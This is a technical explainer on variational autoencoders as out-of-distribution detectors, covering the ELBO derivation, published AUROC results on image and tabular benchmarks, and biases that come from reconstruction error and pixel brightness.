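# Why the evidence lower bound of a variational autoencoder is a weak out-of-distribution detector

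## What a VAE computes and why its ELBO looks like a detector

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that learns the probability distribution of a collection of data, such as photographs, and can then generate new examples of the same kind. It is trained by maximizing the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a single number for each input that is at most the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that input. The ELBO is a weak detector of unfamiliar inputs in practice, but it looks suitable because training raises it on the training data, so an input unlike that data should get a low ELBO. On some standard pairs of image collections, the unfamiliar images even score higher. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that a VAE trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of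 house numbers.

### Detection as a threshold on a score

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. An OOD detector computes a score s(x) for each input x and flags x if the score exceeds a threshold τ. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats the task as binary classification with two kinds of error, false alarms (flagging an in-distribution input) and misses (failing to flag an OOD one). Raising τ gives fewer false alarms but more misses, so the right setting depends on how harmful each kind of error is in the application. With a VAE, the obvious score is the negative ELBO, so that a higher score indicates an input less like the training data.

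The task matters for deployed systems because a classifier returns an answer even for inputs its training did not cover. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a sign detector for the European market that meets a Chinese traffic sign. The car is then outside the conditions for which its developers argued that it is safe, and a separate monitor has to detect this. The review found that many researchers build such monitors from autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, of which the VAE is a probabilistic version. In one driving monitor it describes, an autoencoder rebuilds the current driving scenario, and the monitor compares the result with the original and applies a threshold to predict when the driving system may start to behave inconsistently.

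### The parts of the model

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE, which treats each observation x as the result of two random draws. The first draws a latent variable z from a distribution p(z), called the prior. The second draws x from a distribution that depends on z, called the observation model p(x|z).

The latent variable z is an unobserved code, usually much shorter than the image, and its usual prior is a standard Gaussian, with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate. A neural network, the decoder, turns z into the parameters of the observation model. For black-and-white pixels the decoder outputs one probability per pixel (a Bernoulli distribution), and for real-valued data it outputs a mean and a variance (a Gaussian). For 8-bit images, *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) uses a decoder that outputs a probability for each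 of the 256 values a pixel can take (a categorical distribution), following Nalisnick and colleagues. In these common versions the pixels are independent given z, so log p(x|z) is a sum over pixels.

The probability that the whole model gives to an input is then

> p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

This is the likelihood, also called the marginal likelihood or the evidence. The integral averages p(x|z) over all latents, weighted by the prior. The resulting distribution can be complicated even when its components are simple. For example, a Gaussian observation model makes p(x) a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians. The value of p(x) is a probability if the observation model is Bernoulli or categorical, but a density if it is Gaussian. A density can exceed one, and it gives a probability only when integrated over a region.

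This integral has no closed-form solution when the decoder is a neural network. Bayes' rule would give p(x) from the true posterior p(z|x), the distribution of latents that could have produced x, but computing that posterior requires p(x).

The encoder avoids this circularity by approximating the posterior. It is a second network that takes x and outputs a distribution over latents, the approximate posterior q(z|x), usually a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation in each coordinate. Older variational methods ran a separate optimization for each data point, whereas a VAE uses the same encoder for every input and needs only a single forward pass for each. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) calls this amortized inference. The drawback is that the quality of q(z|x) for a new input depends on how well the encoder generalizes to it.

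### Two forms of the ELBO

The derivation in Kingma and Welling's 2019 introduction shows exactly what the bound leaves out. Bayes' rule gives, for every latent z,

> log p(x) = log p(x, z) − log p(z|x)

where p(x, z) = p(x|z) p(z) is the joint distribution. Adding and subtracting log q(z|x) changes nothing:

> log p(x) = { log p(x, z) − log q(z|x) } + { log q(z|x) − log p(z|x) }

The left side does not contain z. Averaging both sides over latents from the approximate posterior, an operation with the symbol E_q, therefore leaves it as it was:

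> log p(x) = E_q{ log p(x, z) − log q(z|x) } + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

The last term is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The term before it is the ELBO. Moving the divergence to the other side gives one form of the bound:

> ELBO(x) = log p(x) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

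The divergence here is the inference gap, the amount by which the ELBO falls short of the log-likelihood because the encoder's answer differs from the true posterior. The other form comes from splitting the joint distribution into its two factors and grouping the prior with q:

> ELBO(x) = E_q{ log p(x|z) } − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term of the ELBO, the reconstruction term, is the average log-probability of the input given latents sampled from the encoder's distribution for that input. The second term, which is subtracted, is the KL regularizer, which measures how far that distribution is from the prior.

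Both forms give the same value, but each contains a different KL divergence, and the two are easy to confuse. The inference gap measures how far q(z|x) is from the true posterior, and a perfect encoder would reduce it to zero. The KL regularizer measures how far q(z|x) is from the prior. It would normally stay well above zero even with a perfect encoder, because a latent code that carries information about x has to differ from the prior.

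We can compute only the form with the reconstruction term, because the other contains log p(x) and the true posterior. For a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior, the KL regularizer is the sum of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) over the latent coordinates, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the encoder outputs. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the sum, while one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). To estimate the reconstruction term, we draw a latent from q(z|x), run the decoder, and evaluate log p(x|z) at the actual input. In their 2013 paper, Kingma and Welling found that one sample per data point was enough for training, given batches of about a hundred.

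That paper also calls the reconstruction term a negative reconstruction error, a phrase taken from work on older autoencoders. Reconstruction error usually means a distance between the input and the decoder's output, such as the mean squared error, but the reconstruction term is an expected log-probability.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to raise the average ELBO over the training set. Because the ELBO equals log p(x) minus the inference gap, this approximately raises log p(x) on the training data, which improves the generative model, and shrinks the gap there, which improves the encoder.

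### Two measures and four image sets

Researchers mostly report how well a detector works as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of in-distribution inputs that it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one, which is how *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) interprets it. Suppose three in-distribution inputs score 2, 3 and 5, and two OOD inputs score 4 and 6. The detector orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector reaches 1 and a random one 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give in-distribution inputs higher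 scores than OOD inputs.

The likelihoods themselves usually appear in bits per dimension (BPD):

> BPD(x) = −log p(x) / (d · log 2)

where d is the number of pixel values in the image. Lower means more likely. The unit comes from data compression. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) equates the negative log-likelihood of a discrete model with the average number of bits that lossless compression of the data would take with a code built on that model, and *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reads BPD accordingly as the cost of storing one color value. Models that output a density can join the comparison if their developers add uniform noise to the pixel values.

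A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which take 24,576 bits to store at 8 bits each. Xiao and colleagues' VAE averaged 4.12 BPD on test images from its own training distribution, or about 12,700 bits per image. Dividing by d makes differences look smaller than they are. A gap of 0.1 BPD between two such images is about 307 bits, which means the model assigns one of them about 2³⁰⁷ times the probability of the other.

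Four public image sets recur in the experiments:

- CIFAR-10 consists of color photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, of animals and vehicles such as dogs, horses, trucks and boats.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of color photographs of house numbers at the same size.
- Fashion-MNIST consists of grayscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags, 28 by 28 pixels.
- MNIST consists of grayscale handwritten digits, also 28 by 28 pixels.

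In the usual experiment, researchers train a model on CIFAR-10 and test it on SVHN, or train it on Fashion-MNIST and test it on MNIST. The images in each pair of datasets have the same dimensions, so the model can evaluate both sets without resizing, and a person can tell the two sets apart at a glance.

### The reasoning behind the detector

The idea that low density signals novelty is much older than the VAE. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) noted that industrial users had difficulty showing that a neural network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs, which differ significantly from the training data, as an important potential source of errors. He examined how the reliability of a network's outputs relates to the novelty of its inputs, and demonstrated a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty, using the monitoring of oil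 flow in multi-phase pipelines as an example.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) gives Bishop's rule in its general form: points with density above a threshold λ count as regular, and the rest count as outliers. λ is often chosen so that the regular region holds a set share of the probability, such as 95%. For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, that share gives a λ of about 0.058 and a regular region from −1.96 to 1.96. The most regular point is 0, where the density peaks.

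Nalisnick and colleagues describe the same idea as a safeguard for a classifier. They would train a density model on the classifier's training inputs and withhold predictions wherever the density is sufficiently low, on the intuition that the classifier saw too few examples there to decide reliably. This was long difficult for images because it requires estimating a density over thousands of pixel values. VAEs and other deep generative models seemed to make such estimates practical.

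Applied to a VAE, the argument needs three premises:

1. OOD inputs have low density under the distribution that produced the training data.
2. The trained model's p(x) approximates that density, including away from the training data.
3. The ELBO, or its reconstruction part alone, ranks inputs as log p(x) does.

If all three hold, OOD inputs get low ELBOs and a threshold can pick them out.

The premise about low density links two different descriptions of an OOD input, one of its origin in a different distribution and one of its location in the space of possible images, where the training distribution has low density. When Xiao and colleagues set out the usual argument, they define OOD as low density, which makes the link true by definition. Le Lan and Dinh trace the link's appeal to everyday language, since people expect an anomaly to be rare and unlikely, and statisticians call the density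 that a model gives to a data point its "likelihood".

Support for the claim that the model approximates the data density comes from the mathematics of maximum likelihood. With p_data for the true distribution, the divergence between it and the model is

> KL( p_data ‖ p ) = E_data{ log p_data(x) } − E_data{ log p(x) }

where E_data averages over inputs from the true distribution. The first average does not depend on the model. Raising the average log-likelihood of the data is therefore the same as lowering the divergence, which reaches zero only when the model and the data distribution coincide. A VAE raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood as a stand-in. For detection, the approximation has to hold in a particular place, since the detector evaluates p(x) on foreign inputs, where by assumption there were few training examples or none. It need not be accurate there in any fine sense. It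 is enough that the model's density at those inputs falls below the threshold.

What it takes for the ELBO to rank inputs correctly follows from the form with the inference gap. For two inputs a and b,

> ELBO(a) − ELBO(b) = { log p(a) − log p(b) } − { gap(a) − gap(b) }

If the inference gap were the same for every input, the ELBO would rank inputs exactly as the log-likelihood does, no matter how loose the bound was. The ranking also stays the same if the gap varies, as long as it differs between any two inputs by less than their log-likelihoods do. A detector that uses only the reconstruction term also needs the KL regularizer to vary too little to change the ranking.

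Monitors of this narrower kind are common. Hodge and colleagues list a detector that scores inputs by the reconstruction probability of a VAE and several that use the plain reconstruction error of an autoencoder. They describe autoencoder-based reconstruction methods as likelihood-based generative models. Some other generative models compute log p(x) exactly, including the autoregressive and flow-based ones that Nalisnick and colleagues also tested. A detector built on a model like this has no inference gap and relies only on the two claims about density.

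## Where the ELBO fails and where it works

The first broad tests of this reasoning, in 2018, contradicted it. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a VAE and two models that compute log p(x) exactly: PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and Glow, a flow-based model that converts an image into Gaussian noise through a series of invertible steps. They ran the two usual experiments, Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The OOD images tended to have higher likelihoods under all three kinds of model.

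The published averages are for Glow. Trained on CIFAR-10, it gave 3.46 BPD on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on SVHN. Trained on Fashion-MNIST, it gave 2.96 on new Fashion-MNIST images and 1.83 on MNIST. The results for the VAE and PixelCNN appear as histograms, in which the OOD images as a group have higher likelihoods. Glow gave similar results with other training sets. When trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, it gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to new CelebA images. When trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, it gave higher likelihoods to SVHN by a wide margin and to CIFAR-10 by a modest one.

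A Glow trained on SVHN reached 2.06 BPD on new SVHN images, about a third of a bit per pixel value better than the one trained on CIFAR-10. But a detector compares different images under a single model. Under the CIFAR-10 model, SVHN images scored better than CIFAR-10 images by more than a bit per value, so the difference between the two kinds of image outweighed the benefit of training on matching data.

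*WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported the reversal for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. The paper also reported that VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST give higher likelihoods to MNIST images.

### A baseline for the VAE

Xiao and colleagues measured the VAE's failure in 2020 as a baseline for their own score, Likelihood Regret. Their VAE had a convolutional encoder and decoder, 100 latent coordinates and a categorical observation model. They resized all images to 32 by 32 pixels. To test grayscale images on a model trained on color photographs, they copied the single channel into all three color channels, and in the opposite case they kept only the first color channel.

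The baseline scored inputs with an importance-weighted estimate of log p(x), which averages probability ratios over several latents drawn from q(z|x) before taking the logarithm. On average, this estimate is at least as close to log p(x) as the ELBO is, so using it should not put the ELBO at a disadvantage.

Besides the public image sets, they made two artificial ones. A constant image has one random value per color channel, repeated at every pixel, and a noise image has an independent random value everywhere. The average BPD, where lower means more likely, came out as follows:

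| Training set | Test images | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 5.98 | 9.38 | 10.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 3.20 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 2.18 | 2.10 | 1.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Constant | 4.21 | 1.35 | 4.01 |
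| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 8.89 | 8.96 | 7.71 |

When the models were trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN images scored better than CIFAR-10 images by an average of 0.49 BPD under the VAE, or about 1,500 bits per image. The gap was 1.40 BPD under Glow and 1.18 under PixelCNN. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the VAE's gap is smaller because its short latent code forces it to ignore some of the information in an image, whereas Glow and PixelCNN model every pixel.

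Two of the noise figures look wrong. A value drawn uniformly from 256 possibilities has 8 bits of entropy, so no model can average fewer than 8 bits per value on such data, but the table lists 5.98 for one VAE and 7.71 for one PixelCNN. The noise images may have been less random than the paper describes, or some figures may be in nats, which the text uses at one point for these differences. The exact sizes of the gaps are therefore uncertain. A mix-up of units would not affect the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

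To compute the AUROCs, Xiao and colleagues drew 5,000 random images from the training distribution's test set and from each OOD set, and treated a lower likelihood as a sign of an OOD input. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, notMNIST letters in various typefaces, and LSUN photographs of scenes. A dash marks a pair with no result in the paper.

| OOD images | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on Fashion-MNIST | Trained on SVHN |
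|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.201 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.074 | – | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 1 | 0.982 |
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.999 | – |
| LSUN | 0.494 | – | – |
| CelebA | 0.465 | – | – |
| KMNIST | – | 0.731 | – |
| notMNIST | – | 0.943 | – |
| Constant | 0.258 | 0.928 | 0.213 |
| Noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first column is the worst. An AUROC of 0.193 means that in about four out of five random pairs, the detector assigns a higher likelihood to the SVHN house number than to the CIFAR-10 photograph. A likelihood threshold high enough to catch 80% of the SVHN images would also flag 97% of the CIFAR-10 images. With MNIST digits as the OOD set, the order is almost completely reversed. Results for LSUN and CelebA are close to chance, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to textures that resemble those of CIFAR-10.

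The result for SVHN hardly depended on the size of the VAE or the weight of the KL regularizer during training. When Xiao and colleagues varied the number of channels in the VAE's networks from a quarter of the original to four times as many, or the KL weight from 0.1 to 10, the AUROC stayed between 0.15 and 0.21.

### Why reversing the rule does not help

An AUROC near 0 means the score separates the two sets well but in the wrong direction. Flagging inputs with a high likelihood instead of a low one would change each AUROC to one minus its value. For the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, this would raise the AUROC from 0.008 to 0.992 on MNIST and from 0.193 to 0.807 on SVHN.

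Reversing the rule would lower the AUROC for noise from 1 to 0, so the detector would rank every noise image as more in-distribution than any CIFAR-10 photograph. LSUN and CelebA would stay near chance. If half of the OOD inputs were SVHN images and half were noise, the AUROC would be about 0.60 with the original rule and about 0.40 with the reversed rule.

The right direction also depends on the training set. On a VAE trained on SVHN, the reversed rule would lower the AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 0.982 to 0.018. To choose a direction, a developer would need examples of the OOD inputs the system will meet. Choi and colleagues point out that density models are attractive for this task because they require no assumption about the anomalies at training time. With representative examples, the developer could train an ordinary classifier to tell the two kinds of input apart.

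A detector can avoid the choice by flagging both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods, but it still misses any OOD image whose likelihood falls within the normal range.

### Successes on images

In the last column of the AUROC table, the VAE trained on SVHN detects MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and noise perfectly and CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. It fails only on constant images, with an AUROC of 0.213. Xiao and colleagues also trained a VAE on MNIST but left out the results table because every score they tried, including the plain likelihood, worked nearly perfectly.

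Choi and colleagues report results for a different VAE trained on MNIST, with a Bernoulli observation model and log p(x) estimated from 16 posterior samples. The AUROC was 1 for Fashion-MNIST, notMNIST and two kinds of noise, and 0.979 for Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. It fell to 0.841 for MNIST digits flipped left to right and 0.800 for digits flipped upside down. Some loss is unavoidable, since a 0 or an 8 looks much the same after a flip. The AUROC was 0 for adversarial inputs, which they had altered to mislead the model. A VAE can therefore pass all the standard comparisons and still offer no protection against someone who deliberately searches for inputs with a high likelihood.

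The results for the two main pairs are thus very asymmetric. Nalisnick and colleagues had already noted this for Glow, which did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images when trained on SVHN. SVHN images tend to get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images whichever of the two sets the model was trained on, so detection works in one direction and fails in the other. Later research links this order to image complexity.

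Adding two AUROCs shows how little the training set matters. If a score depended only on the image and not on the training data, its AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 and its AUROC for the reverse task would add up to exactly 1, because it would get every pair of images right in one task and wrong in the other. Two perfect detectors would add up to 2. For the VAE of Xiao and colleagues, the sum is 0.193 + 0.982, or about 1.18. Training does move the scores in the right direction, but most of the 0.982 could come from a fixed tendency to assign SVHN images a higher ELBO. A high AUROC on one pair of datasets is therefore weak evidence on its own that a VAE has learned to recognize images unlike its training data.

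Noise fits the same pattern at the opposite extreme, with the lowest likelihoods under every model in the BPD table. Constant images fit less well. The VAEs trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN give them higher likelihoods than images from their own training distributions, but the VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST detects them with an AUROC of 0.928. That success depends on the type of model as well as the data. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave constant images a higher likelihood than Fashion-MNIST images (1.35 versus 3.25 BPD).

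### Scoring the latent code

All of these results come from scoring an image's pixels. A detector could instead score the latent code, or embedding, that the encoder produces, by estimating how likely that code is among the codes of the training images. *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (Braun, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2025) compares VAEs with a different kind of model this way.

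A probabilistic circuit is a network of weighted sums and products of simple distributions. If its structure meets certain conditions, it can compute the probability of any subset of its variables exactly in a single pass. Braun and colleagues built a circuit that models images and embeddings jointly, and attached a neural decoder with the same architecture as their VAE's. They trained both models on MNIST and calculated log p(z), the log-likelihood of the embedding, for MNIST and other image datasets. The circuit computes this value exactly, but for the VAE they had to approximate it with the aggregated posterior, the average of the encoder's output distributions over the training set.

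The VAE's scores for MNIST and for the other sets overlapped so much that Braun and colleagues call detection almost impossible. The circuit separated MNIST from nearly all the other sets, with a minor overlap for Fashion-MNIST. Braun and colleagues present this as an initial exploration and show histograms without AUROCs, so the size of the circuit's advantage is unclear.

This is consistent with the near-perfect results for VAEs trained on MNIST, which came from pixel likelihoods. An encoder can place a picture of a shoe in the same region of the latent space as the digits, and the decoder can still give the shoe's pixels a very low probability. The comparison suggests that a VAE's embeddings can be a poor basis for detection even when the pixel likelihood works well for the same training set.

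### Tabular data

The reversal seems to be much rarer outside images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tests likelihood thresholds on all 47 tabular datasets of ADBench, a public benchmark for anomaly detection. The model is NICE, an early and fairly simple flow that computes log p(x) exactly, without an ELBO. Kim and colleagues trained it on half of each dataset's normal records and tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies. They compared it with 13 other detectors and averaged the results over ten runs.

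The flow had the highest mean AUROC, 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the next-best method. Its AUROC fell below 0.6 on five datasets and below 0.5 on only one, yeast, where it was 0.465. Eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5 on yeast, and the best of the 13 reached only 0.63. However, Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings by its average AUROC over all the datasets. This treats the methods equally, but someone without labeled anomalies could not choose settings this way and might get worse results.

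They also propose a stricter definition of the "counterintuitive phenomenon", which requires more than a low AUROC. Most competing detectors must beat the likelihood, and even the narrowest of their leads must exceed a set margin. None of the 47 datasets meets this definition at any margin they tried from 0.3 to 0.6. Using the narrowest lead makes the definition hard to satisfy, since a single competitor that is barely ahead rules a dataset out. But using the largest lead would give the same result, because no competitor led by more than 0.17 on any dataset.

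Kim and colleagues give two reasons why tables differ from images. One is the number of dimensions. Most ADBench datasets have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Let P be the distribution of normal data, Q that of the anomalies, and H the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a model that matches P exactly, the difference between the average log-likelihoods of normal data and anomalies is

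> E_P{ log p(x) } − E_Q{ log p(x) } = KL( Q ‖ P ) + H(Q) − H(P)

Anomalies score higher than normal data on average if the entropy of the normal data exceeds that of the anomalies by more than the divergence between the two distributions. If the features are independent and each contributes to the anomalies' higher average score, the gap between the average scores grows in proportion to the number of features. Under further assumptions about how much individual scores vary, the AUROC falls as features are added.

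To test this, Kim and colleagues compressed images to fewer, approximately independent components and trained another flow, RealNVP, on them. With CIFAR-100 (a dataset much like CIFAR-10 with more categories) for training and SVHN as the OOD set, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. With the datasets swapped, it fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Using fewer dimensions moved both results toward chance and weakened the reversal, but did not eliminate it. Low dimension can explain why tabular data lack the extreme reversals of the image experiments, but not why the AUROC on tabular data is usually well above 0.5. That also depends on whether normal records are more spread out than anomalies, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge is unknown for real data.

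The other reason is that neighboring pixels are strongly correlated, while the columns of a table are usually less so. Kim and colleagues measure this roughly by dividing a dataset's intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the data varies in, by its number of features. The ratio was at most 2% for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but between 39% and 81% for four tabular datasets they list. Of the 28 tabular datasets on which the flow did not rank among the top two methods, 82% had a ratio below 0.5. That figure would be more informative with the corresponding share for the 19 datasets on which the flow ranked in the top two.

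A check on the widest dataset, InternetAds, was inconclusive. Kim and colleagues reduced its 1,555 features to 500 components, which gave an AUROC of 0.818. Dropping another tenth of the components raised it to 0.858, as expected from the argument about dimensions, but the flow scored highest, 0.875, with all the original features. Kim and colleagues also warn that genetic data, with tens of thousands of similar and correlated features, may not behave like ordinary tabular data.

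This evidence is indirect for VAEs because it supports thresholding the likelihood on ordinary tables, and a VAE replaces the likelihood with a lower bound. The result would apply to a VAE only if the VAE models the normal records about as well as the flow does, and if its inference gap differs too little between normal and anomalous records to change their order.

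## Reconstruction error is not likelihood

Many VAE detectors leave out the KL regularizer and score an input only by how well the decoder reconstructs it. The usual justification is that a poor reconstruction indicates low density. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) takes a low reconstruction term to mean that the input lies in a low-density region of the normal data, and presents plain reconstruction error as a simplification of that term. The names of the two quantities also overlap, since *MST-GAT* (2023), which describes an anomaly detector for time series, calls p(x) itself the "reconstruction probability", a name other researchers use for the reconstruction term.

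Reconstruction error is a distance between an input and its reconstruction, and computing it requires no probabilities. Turning this error into the ELBO's reconstruction term requires an observation model, and going from that term to log p(x) also requires the prior over latents. Either step can change which of two inputs ranks higher.

### Squared error under a Gaussian decoder

The error and the term are closest when the decoder is Gaussian and has the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value. The log-density is then

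> log p(x|z) = − ‖x − m(z)‖² / (2σ²) − (d/2) log(2πσ²)

where m(z) is the decoder's output, d is the number of pixel values, and ‖x − m(z)‖² is the squared error summed over all of them. The first part is the squared error times a fixed factor. The second part is a constant set by the variance, the same for every image. Ranking images by the reconstruction term is therefore the same as ranking them by squared error, averaged over latents from q(z|x).

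The factor still matters once a detector adds anything else to the term, as the ELBO does. Take two 32-by-32 color images whose mean squared errors differ by 0.005 per value, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Over 3,072 values the difference adds up to 15.36. Dividing by 2σ² turns this into 7.7 nats if σ is 1 and 768 nats if σ is 0.1. Suppose the KL regularizers of the two images differ by 50 nats in the opposite direction. The KL regularizer then decides the order of the ELBOs at σ = 1, and the reconstruction term decides it at σ = 0.1, although the squared errors are the same in both cases. (In practice, a model trained with a different σ would also produce different reconstructions.)

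Some decoders output a separate σ for each pixel, and then the two rankings can differ even without the KL regularizer. A pixel that is off by 0.1 contributes 0.88 nats to the reconstruction term if its σ is 0.1 and −0.25 if its σ is 0.5. A pixel that is off by 0.5 contributes −11.1 nats if its σ is 0.1 and −0.73 if its σ is 0.5. An image with a larger total squared error can therefore have a higher reconstruction term if its errors fall on pixels where the decoder gives a large σ.

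### A VAE small enough to solve exactly

The relation between the reconstruction term and log p(x) is easiest to see in a model where every quantity can be computed exactly. Let x have two coordinates and let z be a single number with a standard Gaussian prior. The decoder's mean is (z, 0) and its σ is 0.1 in both coordinates. This model generates points close to the horizontal axis, mostly between −2 and 2.

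For this model, the true posterior is a Gaussian with mean 100x₁/101 and variance 1/101, where x₁ is the first coordinate of x. Suppose the encoder outputs this posterior. The inference gap is then zero, and the ELBO equals log p(x). Integrating over z shows that the two coordinates of x are independent Gaussians, the first with variance 1.01 and the second with variance 0.01.

The input A = (0.5, 0.1) lies among the data, one σ off the axis. The input B = (8, 0) lies on the axis, but about eight standard deviations from the center.

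| | A = (0.5, 0.1) | B = (8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the posterior mean | 0.0100 | 0.0063 |
| Reconstruction term | 1.771 | 1.959 |
| KL regularizer | 1.935 | 33.182 |
| log p(x) | −0.164 | −31.223 |

B has a smaller squared error and a better reconstruction term than A, but A's density under the model is about 30 trillion times B's. A detector that used either reconstruction score would rank A as further out of distribution than B.

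The reason is that the reconstruction term conditions on a latent inferred from x. Given B, the encoder outputs latents near 7.92, and from 7.92 the decoder produces (7.92, 0), which is almost exactly B. The term measures how accurately the decoder reproduces B from such a latent, but ignores how improbable the latent is under the prior, where the chance of drawing a z of 7.92 or more is about one in 10¹⁵. The likelihood includes that improbability, so it is very low for B. In this example the KL regularizer adds exactly the missing penalty, because the encoder is perfect and the prior correctly describes the latents of the training data.

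By contrast, A's small offset from the axis is ordinary noise under the model, but the decoder cannot reproduce it from any latent, so the whole offset counts as reconstruction error.

### Gray pixels score worse than black ones

Squared error treats a given deviation the same way at every brightness, but other observation models do not. A Bernoulli decoder outputs a value m between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pixel with brightness x contributes

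> x log m + (1 − x) log(1 − m)

to log p(x|z). The Bernoulli distribution is meant for pixels that are fully black (0) or fully white (1), but developers often apply the formula to the grays in between. For any x, the contribution is highest when m equals x, which is a perfect reconstruction. That maximum is 0 for a black or white pixel and log 0.5, or −0.693, for a mid-gray one.

A uniformly mid-gray image with 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, can therefore score no better than −543 nats, while a black image can reach 0. Both images get these scores when they are reconstructed perfectly. Even a bad reconstruction of the black image, with m = 0.4 at every pixel, scores −400, which is higher than the score for the perfect reconstruction of the gray one.

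*Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues, 2022) measured this bias in trained models. Its main decoder used the continuous Bernoulli, a variant whose density integrates to one over brightnesses from 0 to 1. This variant has the same problem, because the density of a mid-gray pixel can be at most 1, while the density of a black or white pixel has no upper limit. A VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST gave its highest likelihoods to clothing images with many black pixels and its lowest to those with many gray ones. MNIST digits, which are mostly black background, received higher likelihoods than the clothing.

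They then evaluated uniform images of every brightness. The likelihood was high for all-black and all-white images and low for those in between, and the score for a perfect reconstruction varied in almost the same way. So most of the bias came from the observation model rather than from poor reconstructions. The bias carried over from the reconstruction term into the estimate of log p(x), which they computed with 100 importance-weighted samples.

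Chauhan and colleagues also found a U-shaped curve with a categorical decoder, in a VAE trained on the CelebA portraits. In principle, such a decoder could avoid the curve by giving probability 1 to the correct value of every pixel, so that a perfect reconstruction scores 0 whatever the image. In practice, a trained decoder always spreads some probability over neighboring values. Values near black or white have fewer neighbors, since no value lies below 0 or above 255, so more of the probability stays on the correct value.

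Contrast also shifted the scores, and the direction depended on the decoder. High-contrast images scored better with the continuous Bernoulli decoder, because more of their pixels are close to black or white, but worse with the categorical decoder, because the VAE reconstructed them less accurately. Two VAEs trained on the same photographs can therefore flag different images as unusual purely because their observation models differ.

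### Correcting for the pixel bias

The correction that Chauhan and colleagues propose subtracts the score that a perfect reconstruction would get:

> corrected score = log p(x) − log p(x | perfect reconstruction)

In the Bernoulli example, the correction adds 543 nats to the gray image and nothing to the black one, so two perfect reconstructions have equal reconstruction terms. For the categorical decoder, where a perfect reconstruction would score 0, the correction is instead estimated from the training images. For each of the 256 values in each color channel, it is the logarithm of the average probability that the decoder gives to the correct value. Neither version requires retraining. The result is no longer a log-likelihood, because the amount subtracted varies with the input.

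To remove the contrast bias, they stretched each image so that its 5th percentile of brightness became 0 and its 95th became 1, clipping values outside that range. They did this to both training and test images in the main experiments.

For the Fashion-MNIST model, the two steps together raised the AUROC for MNIST to 1. For the CelebA model, the AUROCs for the four other photographic datasets were between 0.47 and 0.79 with the uncorrected likelihood and between 0.85 and 0.88 with the corrected one. An ablation showed that contrast stretching was essential for photographs, so the subtraction alone does not explain these gains.

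The method helped much less with CIFAR-10. In the appendices, Chauhan and colleagues report corrected AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.66 for every OOD set except noise. They suspected that CIFAR-10 is too varied, so they trained separate VAEs on its airplanes, ships, frogs and deer. The average AUROC rose by 0.06 to 0.20 but stayed lower than for the more uniform datasets.

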